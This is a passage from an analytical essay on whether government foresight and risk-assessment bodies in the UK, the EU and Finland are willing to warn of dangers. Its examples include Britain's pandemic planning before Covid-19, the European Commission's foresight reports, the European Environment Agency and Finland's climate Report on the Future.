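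| Edition | Influenza: deaths | New disease: deaths | New disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023, official figures showed more than 225,000 UK deaths involving Covid-19, over a thousand times the 2019 risk assessment's figure for a new disease and about a quarter of its figure for influenza.

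The small numbers came from SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed nobody in Britain. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advised the Department of Health, judged an outbreak of a new disease likely but said that beyond this it could offer "no estimate of likelihood or impact". The department nevertheless based its scenario on SARS alone, and planners received a figure of 200 deaths. Hallett calls this a significant error.

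Officials also made opposite assumptions about the two diseases. They left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario, on the ground that the effect would depend on the virus. In the 2019 scenario for a new disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring it under control. Nobody therefore had a reason to plan for mass testing or mass quarantine, because they assumed that influenza could not be stopped and that an outbreak of any other disease would end early.

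The lists also contained a reassurance that was probably false. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked the government for the plan, she received only an interim plan that one health agency had written in 2003 and a 2014 document on a related virus that another agency had meant for internal use. She is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

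Some senior advisers complained in private about the method. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then head of the Government Office for Science, wrote to the Prime Minister, David Cameron, that the government used the list fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He repeated the point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In July 2019 his successor, Patrick Vallance, wrote to Katharine Hammond, the head of the Secretariat, that the list took too little account of how one emergency can set off or worsen another. Hammond agreed this was worth exploring. She later told the Inquiry that the Secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" to plan for several kinds of pandemic.

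Walport and Vallance both stayed in post for years after these letters, which is some evidence that a chief scientist can criticise the centre of government in private without being punished. But their complaints were technical, and in the passages Hallett quotes, neither warned that a coronavirus could kill on anything like the scale of influenza.

### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

Officials rehearsed two outbreaks in 2016. The Chief Medical Officer, Sally Davies, was worried about how England would cope with a large outbreak of MERS, a deadlier relative of SARS. In response, the Department of Health commissioned Exercise Alice, according to Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016). On 15 February, participants worked through a scenario that began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts.

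Participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before, and debated whether isolation in Britain should be voluntary. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a test for the virus with a plan to scale up testing capacity, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

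The Department of Health was responsible for assigning these actions but left them unassigned. Nobody completed the South Korean paper or the quarantine planning. The department had a separate project on quarantine in East Asia, but put it on hold in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise". When a member of the public later asked what had become of the 12 actions, UKHSA (2023), the successor to Public Health England, pointed to published guidance on MERS. It added that several of the actions had been outside its predecessor's remit.

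In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic in its seventh week, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Public Health England concluded in its report that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

In February 2017 Prime Minister Theresa May discussed pandemic flu with other ministers at a subcommittee of the National Security Council. They agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home and taking more radical measures against transmission. Nobody mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took on the follow-up, but its work plan left out both ideas. Hancock said he had found the board's existence reassuring. The subcommittee never met again, and the board did not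 meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The board's programme fell two years behind, then slipped further because resources were short and the government was preparing for a no-deal exit from the European Union. Cygnus had produced 22 detailed lessons. An official told the Inquiry that eight recommendations had been only partly completed and about six not completed at all.

Ministers took part in Cygnus, and during the exercise Jeremy Hunt, then Health Secretary, refused to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country. The Alice report took almost five years to reach a minister. The government told Parliament in a written answer that, according to its records, Jo Churchill was the first to get a copy, on 1 December 2020, after someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. It added that ministers receive routine updates on such exercises, so some may have heard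 of it earlier.

Organisations outside central government were less well informed. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, through another body's legal action. Private care home providers could not learn from it either, although one of its lessons concerned hospital plans to move patients into social care. The Association did not hear of Alice until autumn 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, told Hallett that knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

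Both reports became public largely because of Moosa Qureshi, a hospital consultant. His lawyers, Leigh Day (2021), credit his requests and complaints with the release of the Alice report in 2021, and his campaign with the release of Cygnus the year before. Public Health England had earlier refused to give details of Alice, citing national security, according to City A.M.'s *Government ran secret coronavirus outbreak exercise five years ago*. The London Economic quotes another reason, that disclosure "could precipitate an unnecessary heightened public concern" and damage confidence in the response to Covid-19. The agency gave way after Qureshi said he would complain to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Freedom of Information Act.

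That refusal was suppression, but it came too late to explain why Britain was unprepared. The more important failure was that from 2016 to 2019 officials did not send the Alice report to the people who would have had to run a quarantine. There is no sign that anyone told them not to.

### Groupthink and full agendas

Hallett concluded that advisers lacked "sufficient freedom and autonomy to express dissenting views" and that groupthink often undermined their advice. The scientists she quotes mostly describe full agendas, and none describes an order to keep quiet. Peter Horby, who chaired NERVTAG, the committee on new respiratory viruses, said the health department commissioned the content of its meetings and did not encourage members to go beyond it. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the same committee, said ministers and officials had "filled" its agenda, which left no time for the unexpected.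 Andrew Pollard chaired the committee on vaccines, which could have advised on pandemics other than influenza, but as far as he knew the department never asked it to.

Jonathan Van-Tam, an earlier chair of NERVTAG, thought this was right and that a government committee should confine itself to its brief. Chris Whitty, who became Chief Medical Officer in October 2019, suggested that committees spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on their own. Otherwise, he said, they become an extension of government. Hallett agreed with Whitty.

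Her evidence raises a problem for Jon Day's remedy of having senior people commission the work. The pandemic committees already had a committed customer, which asked them about influenza and small outbreaks of other diseases, and they answered those questions.

Many of those who had been in charge blamed groupthink, including Cameron, Hunt, Whitty and George Osborne, the former Chancellor. That explanation is convenient for them because it spreads the blame over everybody, and Hallett herself notes that on its own the word only describes an outcome. Two witnesses rejected it: Jenny Harries, the head of UKHSA, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on public health structures. Kirchhelle said that the weaknesses were already well known when Covid-19 arrived and that officials had not acted on the warnings. If he is right, the failure to fix known weaknesses mattered more than groupthink.

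### Where the pandemic warning failed

Britain faced two dangers, and the warnings about them failed at different stages. One danger was that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, even of the kind it expected. Officials saw this, and the report on Exercise Cygnus stated it plainly. The report was poorly circulated and did not reach councils and care homes, but the people with the power to act had taken part in the exercise. The warning failed at the last stage, when the government set up a board to deal with the problem and then let the board stop meeting.

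The other danger was a coronavirus pandemic on the scale of influenza. Here the failure came mostly at the first stage, because hardly anyone in government saw the danger. Participants in Exercise Alice identified many of the right tools, but for an outbreak of 50 cases, and no exercise in any of the four nations tested a larger outbreak of a new disease. Several government departments told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejected this because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do.

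A simpler explanation, supported by good evidence, is that the experts were candid but wrong. Experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest threat, and most of them had nothing to fear from the British health department. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, an international ranking from outside government, placed the UK second in the world for preparedness and first for rapid response to an epidemic. Since people who could speak frankly without risk made the same mistake, fear of ministers cannot have been the main cause. South Korea and Taiwan, which had suffered bad outbreaks of MERS and SARS respectively, did better in early 2020. This suggests that recent experience mattered more than formal independence.

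Honest error doesn't explain everything, though. The pathogens committee was right in 2013 about how little it knew, but its caveat had no effect on the planning figure. Officials may just have needed a number to enter. They may also have been comfortable with one that required no new plan, although nothing Hallett quotes shows this. Nor does error explain the shelved work on quarantine, which the department had already recognised as a problem. Dependence probably did its harm through the department's control of the agenda. The department owned the plan, chose the scenario and set the experts' questions, so it had little need to censor their answers.

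### Red teams and a statutory body

Hallett made ten recommendations, two of which bear directly on candour. One was the regular use of red teams, groups from outside government and the civil service whose job is to attack the assumptions behind a plan. She argued that outsiders can ask difficult questions without the fear of personal or professional repercussions that colleagues may feel. The officials who compiled the risk lists already had "challenge groups", but at least one of these had a narrow remit and little say in what it examined. A red team would be limited in the same way if the department chose its questions.

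Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, also wanted an independent statutory body for the whole UK to advise on preparedness and make recommendations. It could also check whether departments were ready, which they had largely judged for themselves until then. In her statement on the publication of the inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, she called this the most important of her proposals. Because the body would be set up by law, it could not simply lapse as the ministers' subcommittee did in 2017.

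The government had already changed the risk list. In 2021 it commissioned the first external review of the National Security Risk Assessment, from the Royal Academy of Engineering, and the 2022 edition included more general pandemic scenarios. It was slower to accept new outside scrutiny. *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reported that the government broadly agreed with Hallett in its January 2025 response but avoided committing to the statutory body. A week later the government told the House of Lords that it agreed with using red teams, and that the Cabinet Office would do more to prepare for catastrophic risks while single departments kept the lead on smaller ones (debate republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025). On the statutory body, the minister accepted the principle of independent scrutiny but wanted time to "consider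 the best mechanism" (*Baroness Twycross*, Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Hallett pressed the point in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). The Cabinet Office (2025) replied on 4 April that a review of resilience would address "further independent scrutiny". Neither Twycross nor the Cabinet Office, in this reply, promised a statutory body. In its June update on each recommendation, the UK Government (2025) marked the one on regular public reports as closed, but not the one on red teams.

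The UK Government responded to the Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, by promising to track its commitments on a dashboard. Publishing progress is better than leaving a board inactive for a year. But the government still decides what counts as progress, and Hallett had found that kind of self-assessment inadequate.

### The ecosystem assessment of January 2026

On 20 January 2026 the government published a 14-page paper, *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security*. It used methods familiar from the risk lists, including a reasonable worst case and stated levels of confidence, as Seddon (2026) explained in *Ecosystem collapse recognised as a critical national security issue by UK government*. The paper concluded that the global decline of ecosystems seriously threatens Britain's food security and economic stability. Some critical ecosystems could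 face collapse within five years. The harm already includes crop failures, worse natural disasters and outbreaks of disease, according to the Planetary Security Initiative's summary, *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026).

The assessment's official author is Defra, the environment ministry. But MarineNews' *Biodiversity loss emerges as national security threat* (2026) and the Center on Global Energy Policy's *New environmental intelligence assessment points to catastrophic security risks* both attribute it to the Joint Intelligence Committee, Jon Day's old committee.

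The paper came out about three months late. The government had planned to publish it in October 2025, before COP30, the United Nations climate conference. MarineNews reported that Downing Street, the Prime Minister's office, had delayed it. *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, said Downing Street had "reportedly" done so. The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds* said the reported reason was that the conclusions were "too negative". The delay is well established and Downing Street's part in it is likely, but the motive is still hearsay.

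The paper became public after Ruth Chambers, of the environmental think tank Green Alliance, made a freedom of information request, according to The Ecologist's *Biodiversity loss 'threat to security'*. The government held no press briefing and ministers apparently made no comment, according to *Landmark national security report on biodiversity loss released with little public attention*, from CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists. The release came in the same week as the World Economic Forum in Davos, which dominated the news.

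It is harder to establish whether anyone softened the text. The Center on Global Energy Policy describes the published paper as an abridged version of the committee's assessment, and The Oxford Scientist cites a report in The Times that the full version warned of mass migration. So a longer text almost certainly exists, and it may be graver. But officials would have to remove secret material from any intelligence assessment before publishing it, and outsiders can't tell whether cuts were made for security or political reasons without seeing the full version.

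The available evidence suggests that the analysts saw the danger and stated it plainly, and that the problems began when the paper was ready for publication. A private assessment graver than the public one would normally count against a unit's willingness to warn. Here it would count against whoever controlled publication, since the analysts had already put the worst in writing. The American *Global Trends* draft met similar resistance at the same stage. In the UK, a legal request helped to get a version released within months, but such requests work only when someone outside government knows the document exists.

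Some of the pressure for a response has come from the public. More than 130,000 people signed a petition calling for a UK-wide briefing on climate and nature risks, and MPs scheduled a debate on it for 16 November 2026, according to the House of Commons Library's *UK-EU agri-food agreement* (2026).

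## The European Commission's foresight staff and the European Environment Agency

The British government could delay its ecosystem paper because it was also the publisher. The European Commission, the executive that proposes EU laws, has similar control over its foresight reports, since it publishes them in its own name and approves everything in them. The European Environment Agency (EEA) in Copenhagen has its own founding law and board, and publishes its findings without asking the Commission. The two often write about the same dangers, sometimes using the same data.

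### Five names in thirty years

Jacques Delors, President of the Commission from 1985 to 1995, set up a small Forward Studies Unit in 1989. Merritt's *Long-term EU thinking* says the unit was part of Delors's private office and especially liked to challenge conventional thinking. Most later presidents have re-established it.

| Unit | Founded | President |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Studies Unit | 1989 | Jacques Delors |
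| Group of Policy Advisers | 2000 | Romano Prodi |
| Bureau of European Policy Advisers | 2004 | José Manuel Barroso |
| European Political Strategy Centre | 2014 | Jean-Claude Juncker |
| IDEA (Inspire, Debate, Engage and Accelerate Action) | 2019–20 | Ursula von der Leyen |

Only Jacques Santer, Commission President from 1995 to 1999, kept the unit he inherited. Barroso changed his own bureau again in 2010, according to Science|Business' *EU's new think tank gets to work*.

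Some of these changes went beyond the name. Juncker brought in an outsider, Ann Mettler, to run his centre, and any commissioner could ask it for advice. Von der Leyen's IDEA is closer to a private office. The President picks its head, deputies and advisers, according to AALEP's *I.D.E.A. THE EXECUTIVE THINK TANK OF THE EUROPEAN COMMISSION*. The European Commission describes IDEA's first task as providing "ideas and inspiration" for the President's core priorities. Such a team can be useful and honest, but its job does not include questioning those priorities.

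Borges de Castro (2024), in *The new Commission needs better mechanisms to anticipate the crises to come*, judged that all but one of these units had been extensions of the President's cabinet. The exception was Juncker's centre, and he thought closing it had set foresight back. He had worked there, so he was partly defending his old employer. Merritt, a former Financial Times correspondent, also thought the centre was forthright, and wrote that nobody had satisfactorily explained why von der Leyen scrapped it.

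She more likely replaced the unit because each new president wants their own people than because she disliked its frankness, since presidents have replaced quiet units as readily as outspoken ones. The effect on staff may be much the same either way. If their unit will probably not outlast the president's term, they have little reason to write anything that only the next president would welcome.

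The Commission also loses some institutional memory when it refounds its foresight unit. In 1999 the Forward Studies Unit published *Scenarios Europe 2010*, which described five futures for the continent, including one with turmoil around the Union's borders. In 2026 an official advisory body urged the Commission to include alternative scenarios in its foresight reports, as if the idea were new.

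The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, provides more continuity because its researchers stay when presidents leave. Borges de Castro called its brainpower "unparalleled" but thought the JRC was too slow and too far removed from the Commission's leaders. Merritt complained that it was frank about the concentration of wealth worldwide but bland about Europe's own ageing, where the remedies would cause political rows. His example, a JRC study which concluded that policy has a "limited ability to affect demographic trends", may show timidity, but the conclusion may also be correct.

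The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS) is a network of officials from the Commission, the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and other bodies. It grew out of a pilot project that began in 2010, after which the Parliament asked for a lasting source of "independent, high-quality inter-institutional analysis", according to ESPAS. The network publishes long-range reports on global trends and scans for early signs of change. A new Commission President can't close it alone, although the head of Juncker's centre used to chair its steering group. But officials write its reports, and they have to avoid offending several institutions.

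### Who approves the Strategic Foresight Reports

In 2019 von der Leyen gave a vice-president, Maroš Šefčovič, responsibility for foresight, and in 2020 the Commission began publishing a Strategic Foresight Report each year. According to EUbusiness, the Commission promised that later editions would inform the President's State of the Union address and the Commission's work programmes. The early reports came from the JRC, Šefčovič's office and a foresight unit in the Secretariat-General, the department that coordinates the others for the President.

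Each report is a "communication", a formal statement of the Commission's position. Other departments comment on the draft before the commissioners adopt it, so a department whose policy looks bad can object before anyone outside the Commission sees it. EU law requires euro-area governments to have an independent body produce or endorse the economic forecasts behind their budgets, but the Commission's own foresight has no comparable check.

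The subjects of the Commission's foresight reports have closely followed its programme. The 2021 report was about "open strategic autonomy", already the slogan of the Commission's trade policy, and the 2022 report was about combining the green and digital transitions, two of von der Leyen's main priorities. The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future's *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021) records Finnish experts' view that the themes of the first report, from 2020, appeared to be political decisions rather than results of foresight. The experts wanted the Commission to look at futures "outside of politically pre-selected parameters".

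Damen (2025) noted in *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* that the Commission did not publish a foresight report in 2024, the year of the European elections. A report on neglected dangers might have been most useful that year, because a new Commission was choosing its priorities for the next five years.

### The 2025 report

The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, titled *Resilience 2.0*, is 17 pages long and states many dangers plainly and with figures. Extreme weather cost the EU €738 billion between 1980 and 2023, with 22% of the loss in the last three years. Biodiversity is declining at an accelerating rate. By 2040 the EU will have 17 million fewer people of working age than in 2023. Three American companies control about 70% of the EU's cloud computing.

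In the text, the Commission is much more guarded about its own policies. It says that the EU is on track to meet its 2030 emissions target but that progress towards its environmental objectives is "still insufficient", citing an EEA monitoring report in a footnote. This is the closest it comes to saying that current policy is failing. The Commission also concedes that its approach to data can hinder innovation and that the EU and its member countries govern technology in a fragmented way. It does not name any EU law that has failed and should be repealed.

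Damen, who works for the European Parliament's research service, found that the report's eight areas for action echoed von der Leyen's political guidelines, and thought they looked more like "a political agenda" than foresight. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups, made a similar criticism in *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), which it adopted by 184 votes to none, with three abstentions. It called the Commission's report "too close to existing political trajectories" and asked the Commission to set out optimistic, pessimistic and highly disruptive scenarios and show how its proposals would hold up in each. The committee's rapporteur, Philip von Brockdorff, told Mazzantini in *Beyond unforeseeable crises* (2026) that the Commission had relied on "linear projections".

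The European Economic and Social Committee also complained that the Commission had not admitted that Europe was falling behind in some technologies. This is a little harsh, since the Commission gives the cloud figure and states that other powers dominate the production of clean technology. But it presents these as risky dependencies and does not ask whether its own rules helped to cause them. The committee's *EESC urges EU to sharpen strategic foresight and prepare for disruptive futures* warns that Europe could lose the race if nobody openly acknowledges such problems. The committee has its own interests here, and used the same opinion to ask for a permanent role in the Commission's foresight.

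*Resilience in a shifting world* (2025), by the JRC's EU Policy Lab, is a rare account of the earlier stages. It describes a workshop and consultations with more than 50 participants from Commission departments, other EU institutions, member countries and elsewhere. The participants sorted a prepared list of more than 50 risks into types, including "black elephants", large problems that everyone knows about but tends to ignore. The most urgent black elephants included climate change, "challenges to transatlantic relations", the EU's shrinking role in global governance, and an accelerating brain drain.

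The published report discusses climate change prominently but never uses the words "transatlantic" or "brain drain". It mentions a "fracturing of the global landscape" without calling relations with the United States a problem, and it discusses attracting talent from abroad but not the people who leave. The Commission had agreed a contentious trade deal with President Trump only weeks earlier, so it had an obvious diplomatic reason to be vague about America.

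This comes close to documenting a difference between what officials knew and what their institution published, but it does not prove suppression. The workshop list was not a draft of the report, and a short report has to leave out most of what its authors discussed. The Policy Lab also published the list on a Commission website two months later, which suggests the Commission was not trying to hide it. It seems more likely that officials could name these risks freely in a workshop or on a blog, but not in a text issued on behalf of all the commissioners.

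The Commission called the 2025 report "transitional" and promised a fuller process, with alternative scenarios, from 2026. The next edition was in preparation in December 2025, with comments open until 22 January 2026, according to Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*. Its subject is the future of the EU in a changing world, and the Policy Lab said it would address the need for "a new narrative for the EU". A new narrative may be useful, but looking for one is an odd way to identify dangers.

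### Has the foresight changed any laws?

Counting adopted recommendations would overstate the 2025 report's influence. The report calls for a Savings and Investments Union to channel household savings into European companies, and for a framework on fairness between generations. Von der Leyen had already promised work on both in 2024, so if they become law, they should be credited to her programme.

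Raw materials are a better example of foresight influencing policy. In 2020 the Commission's first example of foresight at work was its communication on critical raw materials, as EU Reporter noted. The communication came out six days before the first Strategic Foresight Report, so the report cannot have caused it, but the JRC had published a foresight study alongside it on the metals that batteries, wind turbines and other technologies would need. A second JRC study accompanied the proposal for the Critical Raw Materials Act in March 2023 and helped to determine which materials the law should treat as strategic. One of the goals of the Act, which took effect in 2024, is that by 2030 the EU should get no more than 65% of its annual needs for any strategic raw material from a single outside country.

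Policymakers did use the foresight work here, although European governments had also learned from the loss of Russian gas in 2022 how harmful dependence on one supplier can be. The case is weak evidence about willingness to warn, because the danger lay mostly abroad and the remedy gave the Commission more to do.

### Anne Glover

Anne Glover, a molecular biologist who had advised the Scottish government, became the Commission's first Chief Scientific Adviser in January 2012. She worked in President Barroso's policy bureau with a very small staff. Her advice to him was confidential, so outsiders could not tell what he had asked her or whether he had listened.

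She said publicly that there was no substantiated case of genetically modified crops harming people, animals or the environment, which annoyed green campaigners and several member governments. In May 2014 she also criticised how the Commission used evidence. She said that officials who were already politically committed to a proposal looked for evidence to support it, and that the consultants they hired had little reason to call it a bad idea if they wanted more work.

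In July 2014 Greenpeace and several other campaign groups asked Juncker, the incoming President, to abolish Glover's post. They argued that it gave one person too much influence, that nobody could scrutinise her advice, and that she had been one-sided about genetically modified crops. Many scientists and learned societies wrote to defend the post. That November Glover told colleagues that the post had ceased to exist along with Barroso's bureau.

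The Commission said the post had been tied to Barroso's term, and that Juncker valued scientific advice but had not decided how to organise it. Many scientists blamed the campaigners. Greenpeace said it wanted better and more open scientific advice, not less. The Commission's account is consistent with how presidents treated the bureau, and nobody has produced a document showing that Juncker acted on the campaigners' letter. But he chose not to renew a post that powerful groups had attacked, and anyone considering a similar job would have noticed.

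In 2015 he replaced the single adviser with a panel of seven scientists, now called the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, whose opinions are public. The EU has since set up a panel of outside scientists for advanced AI too. Publishing the group's opinions partly answered the complaint about secrecy, and the advisers have still been willing to criticise EU law. In 2018, after a court ruled that gene-edited crops fell under the EU's law on modified organisms, the group said publicly that the law was no longer fit for purpose. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023. A panel is also harder to attack than a single adviser, because critics would have to discredit seven people.

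### The European Environment Agency's legal position

The EEA exists under an EU regulation, first adopted in 1990, which only the EU's lawmakers can repeal. The regulation tasks the agency with supplying objective, reliable and comparable information on the environment. It also requires a report every five years on the environment's condition and prospects, so the agency can't skip one because of an election.

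The EEA's management board adopts the work programme and appoints the executive director. It has one member from each of the 32 member countries, five of which are outside the EU, along with two from the Commission and two scientists whom the European Parliament designates. The Commission also proposes candidates for director, gives an opinion on the work programme, and proposes the EU subsidy that pays for much of the agency's work. The EEA is partly embedded by the definition used here, but the Commission does not control its texts.

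The agency is independent of the Commission, but other groups can still influence it. In May 2012 the European Parliament postponed approval of the agency's 2010 accounts, partly because its director had been a trustee of Earthwatch, an environmental charity that had dealings with the agency. An environmental body may well be too sympathetic to environmentalists, which would make it more likely to warn too much than to keep quiet.

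### *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*

In 2001 the EEA published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a set of 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, overfishing and "mad cow" disease. Each recorded when someone first gave a credible warning and what the authorities then did. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999. The chapter on mad cow disease criticised a British agriculture ministry that was responsible for both protecting consumers and promoting the food industry. One of the volume's 12 lessons was that regulators should be independent of interested parties.

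A second volume in 2013 added about 20 cases and addressed the objection that histories of ignored warnings make warnings look good because they leave out the ones that proved false. Two contributors, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and judged that only four were. One was the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Their sample included only alarms that critics had singled out, so it can't show how often warnings in general are wrong.

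The volumes are frank, but most of what they criticize was safely in the past. They probably helped make the precautionary principle more respectable, though particular laws are hard to trace to either volume. The principle holds that authorities may act before they have full proof of harm, and the Commission had already published its own policy on it in 2000, a year before the first volume.

### The 2024 climate risk assessment

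The European Climate Risk Assessment, which the EEA published on 11 March 2024, dealt with current policy. The Commission had announced the assessment in 2021, so the agency had a customer for it. It described 36 major climate risks to Europe. For each one, the assessors judged how severe the harm could become, how ready existing policies were, and whether the EU or its member countries were responsible for acting. They found that more than half of the risks needed more action at once and that eight were urgent, including risks to coastal ecosystems, to people exposed to heat, and to the EU's fund for helping countries after disasters. Overall, they judged that policy was lagging well behind the growth in risk. The agency and its outside experts scored the risks themselves, whereas in the British risk assessment the department responsible for a risk helped to score it.

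The Commission replied the next day with a communication on managing climate risks, which mostly urged better use of existing laws and funds. In July 2024 von der Leyen promised a climate adaptation plan. By December 2026 a "proposed European Climate Resilience Law" was among the decisions facing EU policymakers, according to the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change's *Europe's choices for the decade ahead* (2026). The assessment and the October 2024 floods around Valencia, which killed more than 200 people, very likely both contributed to the proposal, but nobody can say how much each did.

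That advisory board has its own legal basis in the European Climate Law of 2021, which created it, and the EEA's management board appoints its 15 scientists. In June 2025, when the Commission was expected to let countries count foreign carbon credits towards the EU's 2040 climate target, the advisory board publicly advised against it. The Commission proposed the credits a month later, and lawmakers then allowed more of them than it had proposed. The advisory board could not stop the policy, but it warned before the decision and was still publishing advice 18 months later.

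### Is the comparison fair?

The EEA's frankness may owe as much to its subject as to its founding law. It mostly measures things such as emissions, water quality and the number of surviving species, and a measurement is easier to defend than a scenario for 2040 from the Commission's foresight staff. The Commission can also often use the agency's bad news to argue for new EU laws. And since national governments carry out most environmental policy, the agency is often criticising them rather than the Commission.

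Comparing how the two bodies treat the same subject gives a better test. The 2025 foresight report cites the climate risk assessment twice, once on threats to food, infrastructure and financial markets and once on the benefits of adapting to climate change. It omits the assessment's finding that adaptation policy lags well behind the risk. Space may be the reason, since the report covers Europe's future in 17 pages.

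Biofuels are a closer match because the danger was the Commission's own policy. In January 2008 it was about to propose that renewable sources should supply 10% of the energy used in transport by 2020, which in practice meant mostly biofuels. Days before the announcement, a JRC working paper leaked. It concluded that the target's costs would almost certainly outweigh its benefits. The Commission proposed the target anyway. The working paper had "Recommendations" in its title, but the version the JRC published later that year was called *Biofuels in the European Context: Facts and Uncertainties*.

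In April 2008 the EEA's Scientific Committee, a panel of outside scientists provided for in the agency's regulation, publicly advised the EU to suspend its biofuel target. The members had jobs elsewhere, so they risked less than the agency's staff would have, and much less than the JRC's researchers. The Commission refused, and the target became law in 2009. In 2015, after years of argument about forests cleared to grow crops, the EU limited the biofuels from food crops that could count towards the target to 7% of transport energy.

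## Finland: one foresight system at three distances from ministers

Finland allows a closer comparison than the EU does, because its foresight bodies write about the same country, often for the same readers. It has a foresight unit in the Prime Minister's Office, a parliamentary committee that responds to the government's foresight work, and Sitra, a fund that is financed from its own capital and answers to Parliament. If dependence on ministers makes a unit less willing to warn, the Prime Minister's staff should be the least willing and Sitra the most.

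| | Foresight unit, Prime Minister's Office | Committee for the Future | Sitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | State budget | Parliament's own budget | Returns on its investments |
| People | Civil servants | MPs, whom Parliament appoints each term | Own staff, under a supervisory board of MPs |
| Answers to | Prime Minister | Parliament | Parliament |
| Final say on publication | The government, for its main report | The Committee | Sitra |

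The Prime Minister's unit is clearly embedded, though it seems to have some independence. SGI's *Sensemaking*, part of a German foundation's regular assessment of governments, reports that the unit explores ideas and scenarios autonomously. Unlike the finance ministry's economic forecasters, it has no law protecting its judgements. The ministries also publish "future reviews" of the main problems in their fields shortly before each election, hoping to influence the next coalition's programme. The timing is clever because officials are writing for a future government, which has no record to defend. A ministry can also use its review to argue for a bigger budget.

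MPs created the Committee for the Future in 1993, after futures researchers and others petitioned for it, and made it permanent in 2000. It has 17 members and, unlike other committees, spends almost no time on bills.

Sitra has the strongest formal position. Parliament founded it in 1967 to mark 50 years of Finnish independence. The Act on Sitra makes it an independent public fund under Parliament's responsibility, as an MP explained in the Eduskunta, the Finnish Parliament. For years the MPs who oversee the Bank of Finland also oversaw Sitra. In March 2019 a cross-party working group proposed a separate supervisory board in *Parlamentaarisen Sitra-työryhmän loppuraportti* (2019), published by the finance ministry (Valtiovarainministeriö), and Sitra later got one. The change was meant to make Sitra more independent, according to a speech in the Eduskunta (2023), but the group could not agree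 on what to do about Sitra's wealth.

### The climate report of 2009

Once each electoral term, the government sends Parliament a Report on the Future, a long study of one subject. The government chooses the subject, although the Committee can press for one in its regular contacts with the Prime Minister's Office. The first report appeared in 1993. For the fifth, Prime Minister Matti Vanhanen's second cabinet chose long-term climate and energy policy.

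The Prime Minister's Office ran scenario workshops and commissioned background studies from outside experts. One study covered how climate policy would affect people on low incomes, and another concluded that Finland could in principle adopt a version of Britain's climate law. The finished report went to Parliament in autumn 2009. It set Finland's first long-term emissions target, a cut of at least 80% from the 1990 level by 2050, and its appendices described four ways to reach it. The office then discussed the report with experts and interest groups at "future forums".

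In Parliament, the Committee for the Future hears its own experts, mostly academics, and writes a detailed formal reply to the government's report. The reply can raise subjects the government left out, and the Committee can propose resolutions that bind the government. It replied to the climate report in 2010. The Prime Minister's Office treated that reply as one assessment of its work, along with an online survey of participants and a self-assessment by its team.

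Five years later, the Climate Act of 2015 put the report's main target, an 80% cut, into law. But EU leaders had endorsed cuts of 80–95% in the same month the report came out, so Finland might well have set a similar target in law without the report.

The office also commissioned an outside assessment from the futures researcher Markku Wilenius and published it two months before the 2011 general election. Wilenius (2011), in *Towards a pioneering status*, found the report careful and unusually clear and detailed by international standards, but he had many complaints. He saw "little merit" in the government writing its climate and energy strategy before the long-term framework. He also thought the report gave too little attention to investment, the countryside and education, and he objected that the scenarios, which showed genuinely different futures, were only in the appendices.

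### What the theme left out

Climate change was a politically risky theme for a government to choose in 2009, but Wilenius thought the report should have given more prominence to several conflicts within it. These included how a large programme of new nuclear reactors would affect renewable energy, and how anyone would sell new energy technology in a country that kept energy prices unusually low. He also thought the report paid little attention to why Finland had so little wind power. At the start of 2010 Finland had 147 megawatts, compared with 995 in Austria and 25,030 in Germany.

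Both omissions mattered. In July 2010 Parliament approved two more reactors, but neither was built. The report had treated wind power as marginal, but its capacity had passed 8,000 megawatts by the end of 2024.

Vanhanen's coalition included the Greens, who opposed new reactors, and larger parties that wanted them. The whole cabinet had to adopt the report, so its drafters had good reason to say little about nuclear power even if nobody told them to. That would be self-censorship in the sense used here, but it is only an inference, and they may instead have thought that the reactor decisions belonged in another document.

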